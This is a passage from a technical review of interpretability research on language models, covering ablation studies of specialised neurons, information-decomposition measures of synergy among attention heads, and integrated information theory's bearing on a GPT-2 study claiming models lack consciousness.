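
In an earlier study, *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion about language. They borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and picked the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. Each unit was one entry in a layer's output vector, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 of them.

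Removing the top 1% of these units left all ten models tested unable to write. Mistral-7B, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Removing the same number of random units had no such effect. Removing just 0.125% of the units caused a large drop in scores on standard grammar and language-understanding tests.

AlKhamissi and colleagues had less success with reasoning. They looked for units that respond more to hard than to easy arithmetic, and expected removing them to reduce performance most on difficult mathematics problems. This happened in three of ten models. A similar test for reasoning about other people's beliefs gave the expected result in four. They used only one benchmark for each ability, and none of the models had more than 13 billion parameters.

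They also concluded that language models lack the brain's separation between language and thought. People with damage to the language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about other people. A language model without its language units can't process the question, so it fails at every task posed in words. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing language neurons barely affected reasoning.

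The two studies selected units for removal in different ways. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units that respond to sentences but not to nonsense, which may help the model read any text. Han and colleagues compared one grammatical sentence with another, so they would not have selected a neuron needed equally for both. Their language neurons determine choices such as "is" or "are", and "himself" or "herself", and a model can lose some of that ability and still follow a physics problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues also removed ten times as large a share of the units, and took them from the stream that every later layer reads. The results are compatible if many tasks depend on the same reading ability, while particular grammatical choices depend on more specialised neurons.

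Choosing units by their activity has another weakness, because a unit can respond to something without being necessary for it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) cites an example from multilingual models. Some neurons were active mainly for one language, but intervening on them directly had almost no effect specific to that language.

### Learned weight masks

Before these studies, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) had already looked for modules by their function. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, they searched for the individual weights that a task needs. They trained a network, froze its weights, and gave every weight an on/off switch. They then trained the switches on one task, with a penalty for each weight left on, so that only the weights needed for that task stayed on. Inverting the switches removes exactly those weights and leaves the rest.

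In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output $a + b$ and $c + d$, each modulo 100. Both sums require the same operation, so one adding module could have done both. The table gives the accuracy for each sum after the removals:

| Network | Weights removed | $a + b$ | $c + d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for $a + b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for $c + d$ | 92% | 21% |
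| Recurrent (LSTM) | those for $a + b$ | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | those for $c + d$ | 99% | 2% |

This is a nearly perfect double dissociation, even though both tasks are addition. The networks had learned the same operation twice, in separate weights. A double dissociation can therefore show that two tasks use different parts of a network without showing that they need different kinds of processing.

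Csordás and colleagues found that weight sharing between tasks depended more on whether the tasks used the same inputs and outputs than on how similar they were. In another experiment, a network that used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication shared more weights between the two operations in its input and output layers than in the layers between.

This suggests another explanation for Han and colleagues' blocks. Tasks in the same domain often have similar answers, such as numbers or feelings, and the researchers measured neurons just before the answer. However, they also found that arithmetic in symbols and arithmetic in words share neurons, even though the answers look quite different, so similar answers are unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

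### Plaut's networks

In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that a network can produce a double dissociation between reading concrete words, such as "cat", and reading abstract words, such as "loss", without having a module for either. Some people with brain injuries are much worse at reading concrete words than abstract ones, and others have the opposite problem. Researchers usually inferred from this pattern that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

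Plaut's network learned to turn spellings into meanings. It used the same connections for concrete and abstract words, but not to the same extent. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so the recurrent connections, which let features support one another, helped them more and made them less dependent on the connections from the spelling. Damage to the connections from the spelling mainly hurt abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly hurt concrete words.

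We can reproduce this with simple arithmetic. Suppose accuracy on abstract words depends 70% on the spelling connections and 30% on the recurrent ones, with the shares reversed for concrete words. Losing half of the spelling connections then lowers accuracy by 35 points on abstract words and 15 points on concrete words, and losing half of the recurrent connections does the reverse. This pattern meets even the stricter test of comparing each task across lesions. The result rules out a single shared resource, since there are two sets of connections. But both kinds of word use both sets, so neither set is a module for one kind.

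A second problem is that chance can affect which deficit appears. In Plaut's network, random damage to the same set of connections sometimes hurt abstract words more and sometimes concrete words. Malharin and colleagues found this too in a simpler network with 80 words and no hidden layer. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed 10% to 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the units for meaning produced selective deficits only for concrete words, so even this simple network had developed a partial division of labour.

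A researcher who picked one patient from each extreme could report a double dissociation that arose by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes this argument about another network with a single mechanism, where the apparent dissociations were only the extremes of a normal distribution.

The objection about luck is weak against Han and colleagues' result, because they chose neurons by their estimated effects, included every pair of different tasks, and found the same pattern in six models. The objection about unequal shares is harder to dismiss. In the example above, the damage to one kind of word is 2.3 times the damage to the other. Social tasks lose 2.1 times as much accuracy when social neurons are removed as when other neurons are, so two shared resources that the domains use in different proportions could explain that result. Language tasks lose 54 times as much from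 removing language neurons as from removing others, so the proportions would have to be extremely unequal, and a resource that one domain uses almost alone is close to being specialised for it.

### The microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording raised a different objection, that a part isn't necessarily specific to a task just because removing it stops that task and not others. Of the 3,510 transistors in their simulated chip, 385 stopped some games but not others when removed. Calling some of these "Donkey Kong transistors" is misleading because their function isn't specific to that game. The test was also crude, since it measured only whether each game started.

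The chip is modular, with registers that store numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that reads instructions. But these modules correspond to operations, and every game uses many operations. A matrix of lesions against games would therefore suggest that a few transistors specialise in particular games, and would not reveal the modules. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation.

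Testing group removals across many tasks partly addresses this objection. We are unlikely to learn anything about other games from a transistor that seems necessary for Donkey Kong. But Han and colleagues identified neurons using one task and found that removing them impaired different tasks in the same domain, so their results do generalise. Their tasks are also narrower than video games and closer to single operations.

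The name "physical reasoning neurons" describes which tasks suffer when these neurons are removed, not what they compute. They might represent materials, compare two objects or choose between a pair of contrasting words. In one example, Han and colleagues zeroed 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons and asked about a rubber band left in a hot car. With its physical reasoning neurons zeroed, the model wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions about the rubber band. When the language neurons were zeroed instead, it got the physics right but made grammatical errors. The two kinds of error differ, but they don't show which operation failed.

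### Specialisation in degrees

The evidence supports a graded form of specialisation, in which some neurons matter much more for one family of tasks than for others. In large models, these families correspond roughly to divisions that neuroscientists recognise. Such specialisation is weaker than modularity in Fodor's sense, which requires a module to be closed to information from elsewhere. Lesion matrices don't test for that closure, and nothing in the architecture enforces it, because neurons for different domains are in the same layers and read from the same residual stream.

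Specialisation also depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied 67 features of English syntax in seven models and found that different types of grammatical agreement use the same units. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to reproduce different forms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Its lesions could isolate circuits for particular functions such as grammatical fluency, but the aphasia profiles were highly entangled.

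Some of this entanglement may come from using neurons as the parts. Suppose a network needs signal $a$ for one task and signal $b$ for another, and two neurons hold mixtures of them:

$$n_1 = a + b, \qquad n_2 = a - b$$

The network recovers $a$ as $(n_1 + n_2)/2$ and $b$ as $(n_1 - n_2)/2$. If we zero $n_1$, the recovered signals become $(a - b)/2$ and $(b - a)/2$, and performance drops on both tasks. Zeroing $n_2$ also damages both. A lesion matrix built from neurons would therefore have no blocks, even though the two signals never interact. If we instead remove the direction that carries $a$, performance on the task that uses $b$ does not drop.

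Saha and colleagues recovered hidden double dissociations in this way in their recurrent networks. They also ruled out poor grouping of the neurons as the explanation, since searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks raised the score only to 0.08, far below what rotations achieved. In language models, they found directions that separate a sentence's grammar from its meaning, but they tested these by retrieving similar sentences, not by ablation. The retrieval test shows that the two kinds of information are separable, but leaves open whether the model uses them separately.

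Overlap can also make a network look more modular than it is. A study that keeps only the top 0.1% of neurons will miss weak contributions from the many others that several domains share. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues detected these contributions only when they removed larger groups of neurons.

### How specialised parts can work together

A network can have specialised parts and still combine what they do. Suppose part A holds one random bit and part B another, and the network has three tasks: report A's bit, report B's bit, and give the exclusive-or of the two. Removing a part sets its output to 0, which causes these losses of accuracy:

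| Part removed | Report A's bit | Report B's bit | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two reporting tasks form a perfect double dissociation, but the exclusive-or depends on both parts together. If we tested only the reporting tasks, we would find modularity and miss the integration. Similarly, *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) points out that language and vision are dissociable in the brain, but that language still shapes how people process what they see.

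Han and colleagues suggest that the need to combine abilities may even cause specialisation. Predicting the end of a detective novel can require deduction, an understanding of people's motives and knowledge of how bullets travel, all at the same time. If the same neurons represented all three, the signals could interfere, and learning one could overwrite another. Separate groups of neurons would reduce both problems.

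Han and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they designed each of their 46 tasks to draw mainly on one domain. Finding integration with the same method would require adding tasks that need two domains at once, such as predicting what someone who is wrong about an object's weight will do. Researchers could then remove each domain's neurons separately and both groups together, and compare the losses on the combined tasks with those on the single-domain tasks.

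## Information measures checked by ablation

The studies discussed so far infer how parts depend on each other from the damage caused by removing them. Researchers can also measure the dependence first, while the network is intact, predict which removals will do the most harm, and then ablate to check. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, did this with attention heads. They concluded that heads in the middle layers of language models combine information, while those in the early and late layers mostly duplicate it.

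### Splitting information into kinds

Their measurements build on partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. It starts with two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that carry information about a target $Y$. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces our uncertainty about $Y$. The decomposition splits the total into redundant information $R$, which either source provides, unique information $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one source provides, and synergistic information $S$, which requires both:

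$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$
$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

We can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns, so we need another rule. A common one sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both copies of the target bit $Y$, then $R = 1$ and the other three terms are 0. If $Y$ is the exclusive-or of $X_1$ and $X_2$, then $S = 1$.

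The rule goes wrong when the sources are two unrelated random bits and the target is both bits side by side. Each source provides one bit that the other lacks, so each bit should count as unique information. But the smaller of 1 and 1 is 1, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information, and 1 bit of synergy to make up the total of 2. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) describes this "two-bit copy problem" in Williams and Beer's original measure, which compares how much information the sources provide without requiring it to be the same information. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that the simpler rule can also report redundancy between uncorrelated sources. They add that no alternative is best for every purpose because some of the properties researchers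 want are incompatible.

### Following information through time

*Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to parts that change over time. Integrated information decomposition, or ΦID, takes the states of two parts at one step as the sources and their states at the next step as the targets. At each step, information can be redundant, unique to the first part, unique to the second, or synergistic, which gives 16 combinations across the two steps. For example, Red→Red is information that each part holds at both steps, and Syn→Syn is information that only the two parts together hold at both steps.

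Mediano and colleagues give an example of pure Syn→Syn. At each step, two random new bits replace the old pair, but the new bits are equal exactly when the old ones were. Neither old bit alone predicts anything about the new pair, but together they predict whether the new bits will be equal, which is 1 bit of information.

ΦID produces 16 numbers for a pair of parts and involves no cut, unlike the Φ of integrated information theory, which is a single number based on cutting a system into parts. ΦID is also not a measure of consciousness. Mediano and colleagues developed it partly because single numbers hide differences between systems. For example, one simplified version of Φ is 1 bit both for the pair of bits above and for a system where one part copies the other's previous state.

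### Finding the synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on 60 short prompts. These ranged from correcting "He go to school every day" to writing a poem about a journey through a desert. The researchers:

1. had the model write 100 tokens for each prompt, and recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector at every token
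2. computed Syn→Syn and Red→Red for every pair of heads from the two resulting series of 100 numbers
3. averaged each head's scores over all prompts and all the pairs it belonged to
4. ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

A high result means that a head's interactions are mostly synergistic. The average was highest in the middle layers, which the researchers call a "synergistic core". They found the same pattern in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they measured experts (sub-networks that the model selects between for each token) instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the earliest training steps and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

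They also treated the pairwise scores as connections in two networks of heads. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, which means short, strong routes between most heads. The redundancy network was more modular, with heads in separate clusters. Earlier work had found the same contrast in the human brain.

### Testing the prediction

If synergy depends on several parts at once, losing a synergistic head should do more harm than losing a redundant one. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues first switched off heads in order from most to least synergistic, and compared the results with those from five random orders. At each token, the ablated model received the text that the intact model had generated, so early mistakes could not accumulate. In all four models tested, the KL divergence between the intact and ablated versions' predictions rose more when the most synergistic heads were switched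 off first.

In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of the top 25% of synergistic heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most with noise in these heads, less with noise in randomly chosen heads, and least with noise in redundant heads. They plot the results of both tests without listing the values, so the order of the effects is clear but their exact size is not.

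They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further on mathematics, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy than updating a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations of the results, and higher accuracy than updating the most redundant half, by about 5 standard deviations. They ran each choice only five times, and if results varied little between runs, even a gap of 5 standard deviations may not be a large gain in accuracy. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

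Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same kind of measurement to five models, using ten school mathematics problems. They then zeroed heads, and accuracy fell faster when they started with the synergistic heads than when they started with the redundant ones. Zeroing heads in random order usually gave a result in between.

### Unrelated heads can look synergistic

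These results show that the ranking identifies heads that matter. Whether those heads work jointly depends on the measure, and the measure inherits the two-bit copy problem. Both studies used the minimum rule. Zhang and colleagues give its extension to ΦID, in which the shared information is the smallest mutual information between any source $s$ at one step and any target $t$ at the next:

$$\text{shared information} = \min_{s,\,t} I(s;t)$$

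We can apply this formula to pairs of bits whose behaviour we know:

| Pair | Red→Red | Syn→Syn |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a bit that never changes | 1 | 0 |
| Two unrelated bits that never change | 0 | 2 |
| Random bits that stay equal or stay different | 0 | 1 |

The formula assigns the unrelated bits twice as much synergy as the pair that carries information jointly. It offsets the excess with negative values in four of the other combinations, and neither study used those combinations in its ranking. The sensible result for the unrelated bits is 1 bit of unique information stored in each and no synergy.

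The table shows only the extremes, since real heads are neither perfect copies nor completely unrelated. But a head could rank as highly synergistic because its output rises and falls steadily and independently of other heads. This would also fit the training result if training makes the heads in the middle layers more different from one another. It could also explain the contrast between the two networks, because a measure that links unrelated heads would produce widespread connections, while one that links similar heads would produce clusters. The synergistic core might then consist of heads with separate functions and no backups, which would be evidence of modularity.

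### The missing control for depth

The most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report no comparison with other heads from the same layers. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, ablating random heads from the same layers as the top five did almost twice as much damage as ablating random heads from the whole model. Middle layers may also matter more for mathematics, whatever kind of information their heads carry. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping a middle layer tended to change what later layers did more than skipping an outer one. They also found that middle layers represent an abstract pattern similarly when the words change, as in "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil".

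Zhang and colleagues controlled for depth in part by not removing heads from the first and last layers. Their result for Llama-3.1-8B is the most useful here because synergistic and redundant heads alternate across its intermediate layers instead of forming one central band. Removing the synergistic heads first still did more harm, so depth probably does not explain the whole effect. A stricter test would compare the most and least synergistic heads within each layer.

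### What the length of an output leaves out

Reducing a head's output to its length discards most of the information in it. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have length 5, so a head that switched between them would look constant, even though they point in different directions and could affect later layers quite differently. Two heads could also vary together just because both react to punctuation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length is a simplification.

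They also measured it before the output projection, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, notes that some heads contribute very little after this projection, and filters them out before classifying the rest to avoid adding noise.

What a score means also depends on the target, the quantity being predicted. In the exclusive-or, the target is the answer, but in the core study it is the lengths of the same two heads' outputs at the next token, so a high score does not show that the heads jointly determine what the model writes. Most of the processing for a token happens as it passes through the layers, which a comparison between successive tokens doesn't capture directly. Mediano and colleagues caution that scores from observation alone show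 only which variables predict which, and that looking one step back can miss relevant effects when the future depends on more than the present state. The second caution is relevant here because attention heads can draw on tokens much further back.

### Groups larger than two

Pairwise scores miss information that requires three or more heads. If a target is the exclusive-or of three random bits, any two of them provide no information about it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss larger groups, but measuring those groups takes a lot of computation. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. The decomposition also gets more complicated as sources are added. It has 18 terms for three sources, according to *Multivariate information measures* (2011), and Riedl and Rosas consider the full version intractable for six or more.

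Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, measured groups of three heads by recording which tokens each head attended to most in 500 mathematics problems. Every group was measured as redundant. But almost every pair of heads in BERT's first layer had an estimated 6.215 nats of shared information, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the most that 500 examples can yield. The estimate reaches this ceiling whenever each head's record is different for every example, even if the heads are unrelated. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether larger groups of heads are redundant or synergistic.

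### Fragility and synergy

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret the damage as support for a theoretical prediction that synergy is fragile and redundancy is robust. Riedl and Rosas make the same generalisation, although they also cite work in which noise strengthened high-order structure. The equations of partial information decomposition show what we lose with source $X_1$:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_2;Y) = U_1 + S$$

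Losing a part that has 1 bit of unique information therefore costs as much as losing a part that has 1 bit of synergistic information. A serial bottleneck is fragile as well. Here are the four small systems from earlier, with the parts' normal values as the sources and the correct output as the target:

| System | Information in the intact system | Loss of accuracy without A |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | 1 bit redundant | 0 |
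| XOR | 1 bit synergistic | 0.5 |
| Chain | 1 bit redundant | 0.5 |
| Separate tasks | 1 bit unique to each part | 0.25 |

The last row gives the sensible answer rather than the minimum rule's. B copies A, so the chain's information is redundant, but the chain is as fragile as the XOR. Redundant information makes a system robust only if the copies reach the output by separate routes.

Measuring information before removing anything makes it possible to tell all four systems in the table apart. The chain and the XOR look the same under removal alone, and the chain and the backup look the same under the information measure alone. In a language model, a head that only relayed another's signal would tend to rank as redundant if the lengths of the two outputs rose and fell together. The damage is therefore more likely to come from heads with separate jobs than from relays.

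Another advantage is that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose heads by synergy rather than by the damage their removal caused. They computed the synergy ranking from ordinary prompts, most of them unrelated to mathematics, so it could easily have failed to predict which heads mattered on MATH. Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so some damage was to be expected.

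Removing pairs of heads would test more directly whether the synergistic heads work jointly. The interaction term from the small systems should be close to zero for heads with separate functions and negative for heads that depend on each other. Researchers could control for depth by comparing pairs with high and low synergy scores from the same layers.

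## Integrated information theory and the GPT-2 single-head study

Integrated information theory defines integration by cutting the connections between a system's parts, whereas an ablation deletes a part. In *Why large language models cannot possess consciousness*, Shin, Cho and colleagues (2025) used an ablation instead of a cut. They removed a single attention head from GPT-2 small, found that its predictions mostly changed little, and concluded that the model has negligible integrated information and is not conscious. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how the theory calculates integrated information.

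### How the theory computes integrated information

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version. It applies to a set of units that each have a few possible states, such as on and off, and that all update together in steps. The calculation starts from a table that gives, for every state of the system, the probability of each possible next state. The table must describe what happens when someone sets the units to a state, not just which states tend to follow each other in normal running. For the system's current state, one then has to:

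1. find the next state that the current state most strongly specifies, and the previous state that it most strongly points back to
2. divide the units into two or more parts and cut the connections into each part, out of it, or both, by replacing the signals with random noise
3. measure how much less strongly the cut system specifies those two states, and take the smaller of the two losses
4. repeat this for every possible division and keep the least damaging cut, judged against the most damage that such a cut could do.

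The loss under that cut is the system's integrated information, $\varphi_s$ ("small phi"). On the effect side, the loss under a cut $\theta$ is

$$\varphi_e = p(s' \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p^{\theta}(s' \mid s)}$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is the next state it specifies, and $p^{\theta}$ is the probability after the cut. Negative values count as zero. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit.

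A set of units counts as one conscious entity only if its $\varphi_s$ is higher than that of every set that overlaps with it. Albantakis and colleagues call such a set a complex. In one of their examples, a network of six units has a $\varphi_s$ of 0.15, but a set of four of those units has a $\varphi_s$ of 0.27, so only the four form a complex.

Within a complex, some groups of units have causes and effects that cannot be split among the group's members, and these causes and effects overlap. Φ, which is calculated last, is the sum of the integrated information of all these groups and overlaps. In the theory, $\varphi_s$ determines whether there is a single entity, and Φ measures how much consciousness it has.

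A system can therefore be hard to split and still have a low Φ. Albantakis and colleagues computed $\varphi_s$ and Φ for six units in a ring, each copying the one before it. The ring had a $\varphi_s$ of 1.74 ibits but a Φ of only 7.65, while six units in a denser network with varied connections had a Φ of 11,452. The ring would still look thoroughly integrated in an ablation study, because deleting any unit would break it.

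### Cutting a link and deleting a part

We can work out $\varphi_s$ by hand for a very small system. Suppose A and B are both off (0), and each turns on at the next step if either is on now (an OR gate). Both will stay off. Silencing A by holding it at 0 changes nothing, because A is already at 0.

Now we leave A alone and replace the signal from A to B with noise. Half the time B receives a false 1 and turns on, so the probability that both units stay off falls from 1 to 0.5. The loss is $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$ ibit, and the cause side loses the same amount. Cutting the links in both directions lowers the probability to 0.25, a loss of 2 ibits. Each cut causes the largest loss possible for it, 1 ibit for the one-way cut and 2 for the two-way cut, so the two cuts tie. Under the theory's rule for ties, $\varphi_s$ is the larger loss, 2 ibits.

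The chain from the small systems, in which B copies A, gives the opposite result. Removing either part reduces the output to chance, but B has no connection back to A, so cutting the links in that direction changes nothing and $\varphi_s$ is zero. According to the theory, a part belongs to a system only if it both affects the rest and is affected by it. Every feedforward system, in which signals travel only one way, therefore has a $\varphi_s$ of zero, including the XOR, even though its output depends on both inputs jointly.

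| System | Effect of removing A | $\varphi_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| OR pair, both off | none | 2 ibits |
| OR pair, both on | B stays on | 0 |
| Chain | output falls to chance | 0 |
| XOR | output falls to chance | 0 |

The result for the OR pair also depends on the system's state. When both units are on, each unit's own signal keeps it on regardless of the other's signal, so noise makes no difference. In these four cases, the only system with integrated information is one that an ablation would not visibly damage.

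Cutting a connection in integrated information theory is similar to resample ablation, since both replace a signal with a plausible but wrong value. In resample ablation, that value comes from the component's activity on real inputs, and every later component receives the same value. The theory instead assumes that all states are equally likely, and each cut connection gets separate noise.

### Inactive and inactivated units

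A unit that is off can still contribute to Φ if it could have been on. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a network of five units. When unit E is on, the network has a Φ of 22.26, based on 23 irreducible groups of units. When E is off, there are still 23 groups and Φ is somewhat lower. When they fix E off so that it cannot turn on, only the other four units form a complex, the number of groups falls to 14, and Φ falls to 3.35.

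All five units are in the same state whether E is off (inactive) or stuck off (inactivated). The two cases differ only in what could have happened. The theory therefore predicts that a nearly silent region of the brain can support an experience, perhaps of empty space, as long as its neurons are able to fire, and that the region contributes nothing if something prevents them from firing.

Zeroing an attention head inactivates it, because its output stays at zero whatever the input. In a system with high Φ, inactivating a part that was already at zero would leave the current output unchanged but could still remove most of the integrated information. An unchanged output is therefore not evidence that Φ was low before the ablation.

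### Hardware and the unfolding argument

According to integrated information theory, a physical system's consciousness depends on its causal structure, not on what it computes. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that this implies functionalism is false for consciousness. Functionalism is the view that a mental state depends on the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of.

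In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues compare a four-unit network with an idealised 117-unit computer that simulates it. The two go through the same sequence of states, although the computer needs eight updates for each step of the network. The network forms a single complex, while the computer as a whole has a $\varphi_s$ of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. The computer also simulated a second network, whose causal structure was very different from the first's, but the computer's own causal structure remained simple.

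Marshall and colleagues argue that larger computers of the same design would also split up, however sophisticated their programs. They leave open whether neuromorphic chips, which imitate the organisation of nervous systems, could do better. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) likewise predicts that a computer would break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs.

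Integrated information theory applies to physical systems, so under the theory an attention head, which is a calculation, is the wrong kind of thing to test. A processor can use the same circuits for one head and then for another. The theory's result for GPT-2 therefore depends on the machine that runs it, and could differ between two machines that produce identical outputs.

Critics see this separation of consciousness from behaviour as a fatal weakness. Their best-known objection is the unfolding argument, published in *Consciousness and Cognition* in 2019. It starts from the fact, which the theory's supporters accept, that a feedforward system can reproduce the behaviour of any recurrent system with discrete states. For the OR pair, we could build a copy of A and B for every time step, with each copy feeding only the next. After three steps, the third copy would be in the same state as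 the original pair. But no unit affects an earlier one, so $\varphi_s$ is zero.

Experiments on consciousness rely on what people say and do. A brain and its unfolded copy would say and do the same things, but under integrated information theory only the brain would be conscious. If reports are good evidence of consciousness, the copy's reports count against the theory. If they are not, it is hard to see how experiments that rely on them could support the theory.

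Albantakis and colleagues accept the equivalence and conclude that consciousness is "about being, not doing". They illustrate this with three small circuits that each count eight coins and then open a gate. The circuits respond identically to every input and pass through equivalent sequences of internal states. However, one has a Φ of 21.01, another has a Φ of 3.64, and the third has a $\varphi_s$ of zero and splits into smaller complexes.

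Marshall and colleagues justify such verdicts by the theory's record in humans. Because we know that healthy adults are conscious, we can test the theory on them and then apply it to machines, with confidence that depends on how well it did in those tests. We extend many theories beyond what we can observe in the same way. But this argument doesn't fully answer the objection, because an unfolded copy of each person would have given the same results in every test that relied on reports.

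Other replies question the role the argument gives to behaviour. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) cites one by Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun with the phrase "beyond functionalism/behaviorism" in its title. The exchange has continued since then, and *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) cites an attempt to refute the unfolding argument and a paper that, judging by its title, argues that first-person experience cannot rescue theories of this type.

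Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, thinks the problem also extends to many theories based on function. Hoel argues that some systems have the same inputs and outputs as a language model but would not be conscious under any falsifiable and non-trivial theory. Hoel counts this against language models being conscious too, because they are so close to these systems.

The dispute is unresolved, but both sides accept that two systems with the same outputs can have very different values of Φ. That is a problem for any study that tries to estimate Φ from a model's outputs. Unlike a purely behavioural test, ablation intervenes inside the model, but Shin and colleagues used it only to observe the effect on predictions.

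### One head and five sentences

Shin and colleagues published their study in December 2025 in the *Journal of Yeungnam Medical Science*. They wanted a substitute for Φ because computing Φ for a language model is infeasible. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* reports that the running time of the available software grows in proportion to $n \times 53^n$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. If GPT-2 small's 144 heads were the nodes, $n \times 53^n$ would have 251 digits.

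Their substitute was the change in perplexity after an ablation. They reasoned that the theory also compares an intact system with a divided one, so if a model predicts text equally well without a part, it must have little integration to lose. They disabled head 3 in layer 0, the first layer, and measured perplexity on five sentences with 39 words in all. The table gives their results and labels, along with the change in average loss per token, which they did not report:

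| Sentence about | Before | After | Change | Change in nats per token | Shin and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a patient with a stroke | 88.18 | 84.81 | −3.37 | −0.039 | may have introduced noise |
| AI in medicine | 90.02 | 84.32 | −5.70 | −0.065 | functionally redundant |
| opening a door | 28.41 | 27.57 | −0.83 | −0.030 | no significant effect |
| neural networks and the brain | 31.15 | 32.02 | +0.87 | +0.028 | marginal contribution |
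| perplexity | 136.93 | 148.22 | +11.29 | +0.079 | significant causal contribution |

The GPT-2 single-head study interpreted the small and negative changes as signs of redundancy or noise. It described the effect on the last sentence as local and not evidence of a nonzero Φ. It argued that a system that keeps working despite structural damage lacks strong irreducible causal relations. It concluded that GPT-2 has a negligible Φ and that current language models are unconscious.

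They also saw support for the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. They took the model's continued fluency after losing a head as a sign that it only manipulates symbols. But a person can also remain fluent after a small brain injury, and we don't conclude from this that they never understood anything.

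### The perplexity changes in log terms

The five changes are hard to compare as Shin and colleagues report them. Because perplexity is exponential in the average loss per token, the same change in loss moves it further when the starting value is high. The change in loss is the logarithm of the ratio. For the last sentence it is

$$\ln\frac{148.22}{136.93} = 0.079 \text{ nats per token}$$

The same change in loss would have raised the perplexity of the sentence about the door by only 2.3. The +11.29 looks exceptional mainly because the sentence it was measured on already had the highest perplexity before the ablation.

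In log terms, the effect labelled significant is only 1.2 times as large as the one labelled redundant, and in the opposite direction. "Redundant" is also the wrong label for a change of −0.065, because removing a redundant head would leave the predictions unchanged, and removing this one improved them.

The average of the five changes is −0.006 nats, with a standard error of 0.026, so they don't establish whether removing the head helps or hurts overall. Single words may account for much of the variation. In a sentence with nine predicted tokens, halving the probability of one of them raises the average loss by 0.077 nats, nearly as much as the "significant" effect. Shin and colleagues report no statistical test.

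The paper says only that the head was disabled. It doesn't give the replacement value, and it refers to a printed listing of the Python code for the procedure. In GPT-2, code that acts after the output projection does not remove a head, a mistake Huang found in another program. Anyone who wants to build on the five numbers should first check where the listing intervenes.

### From small losses to low Φ

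Even if the code is right and the head does matter little, it is only one of 144. Shin and colleagues removed no other heads for comparison, either singly or in groups, so the result doesn't show whether most components are dispensable, let alone whether the model would still work with many of them removed together.

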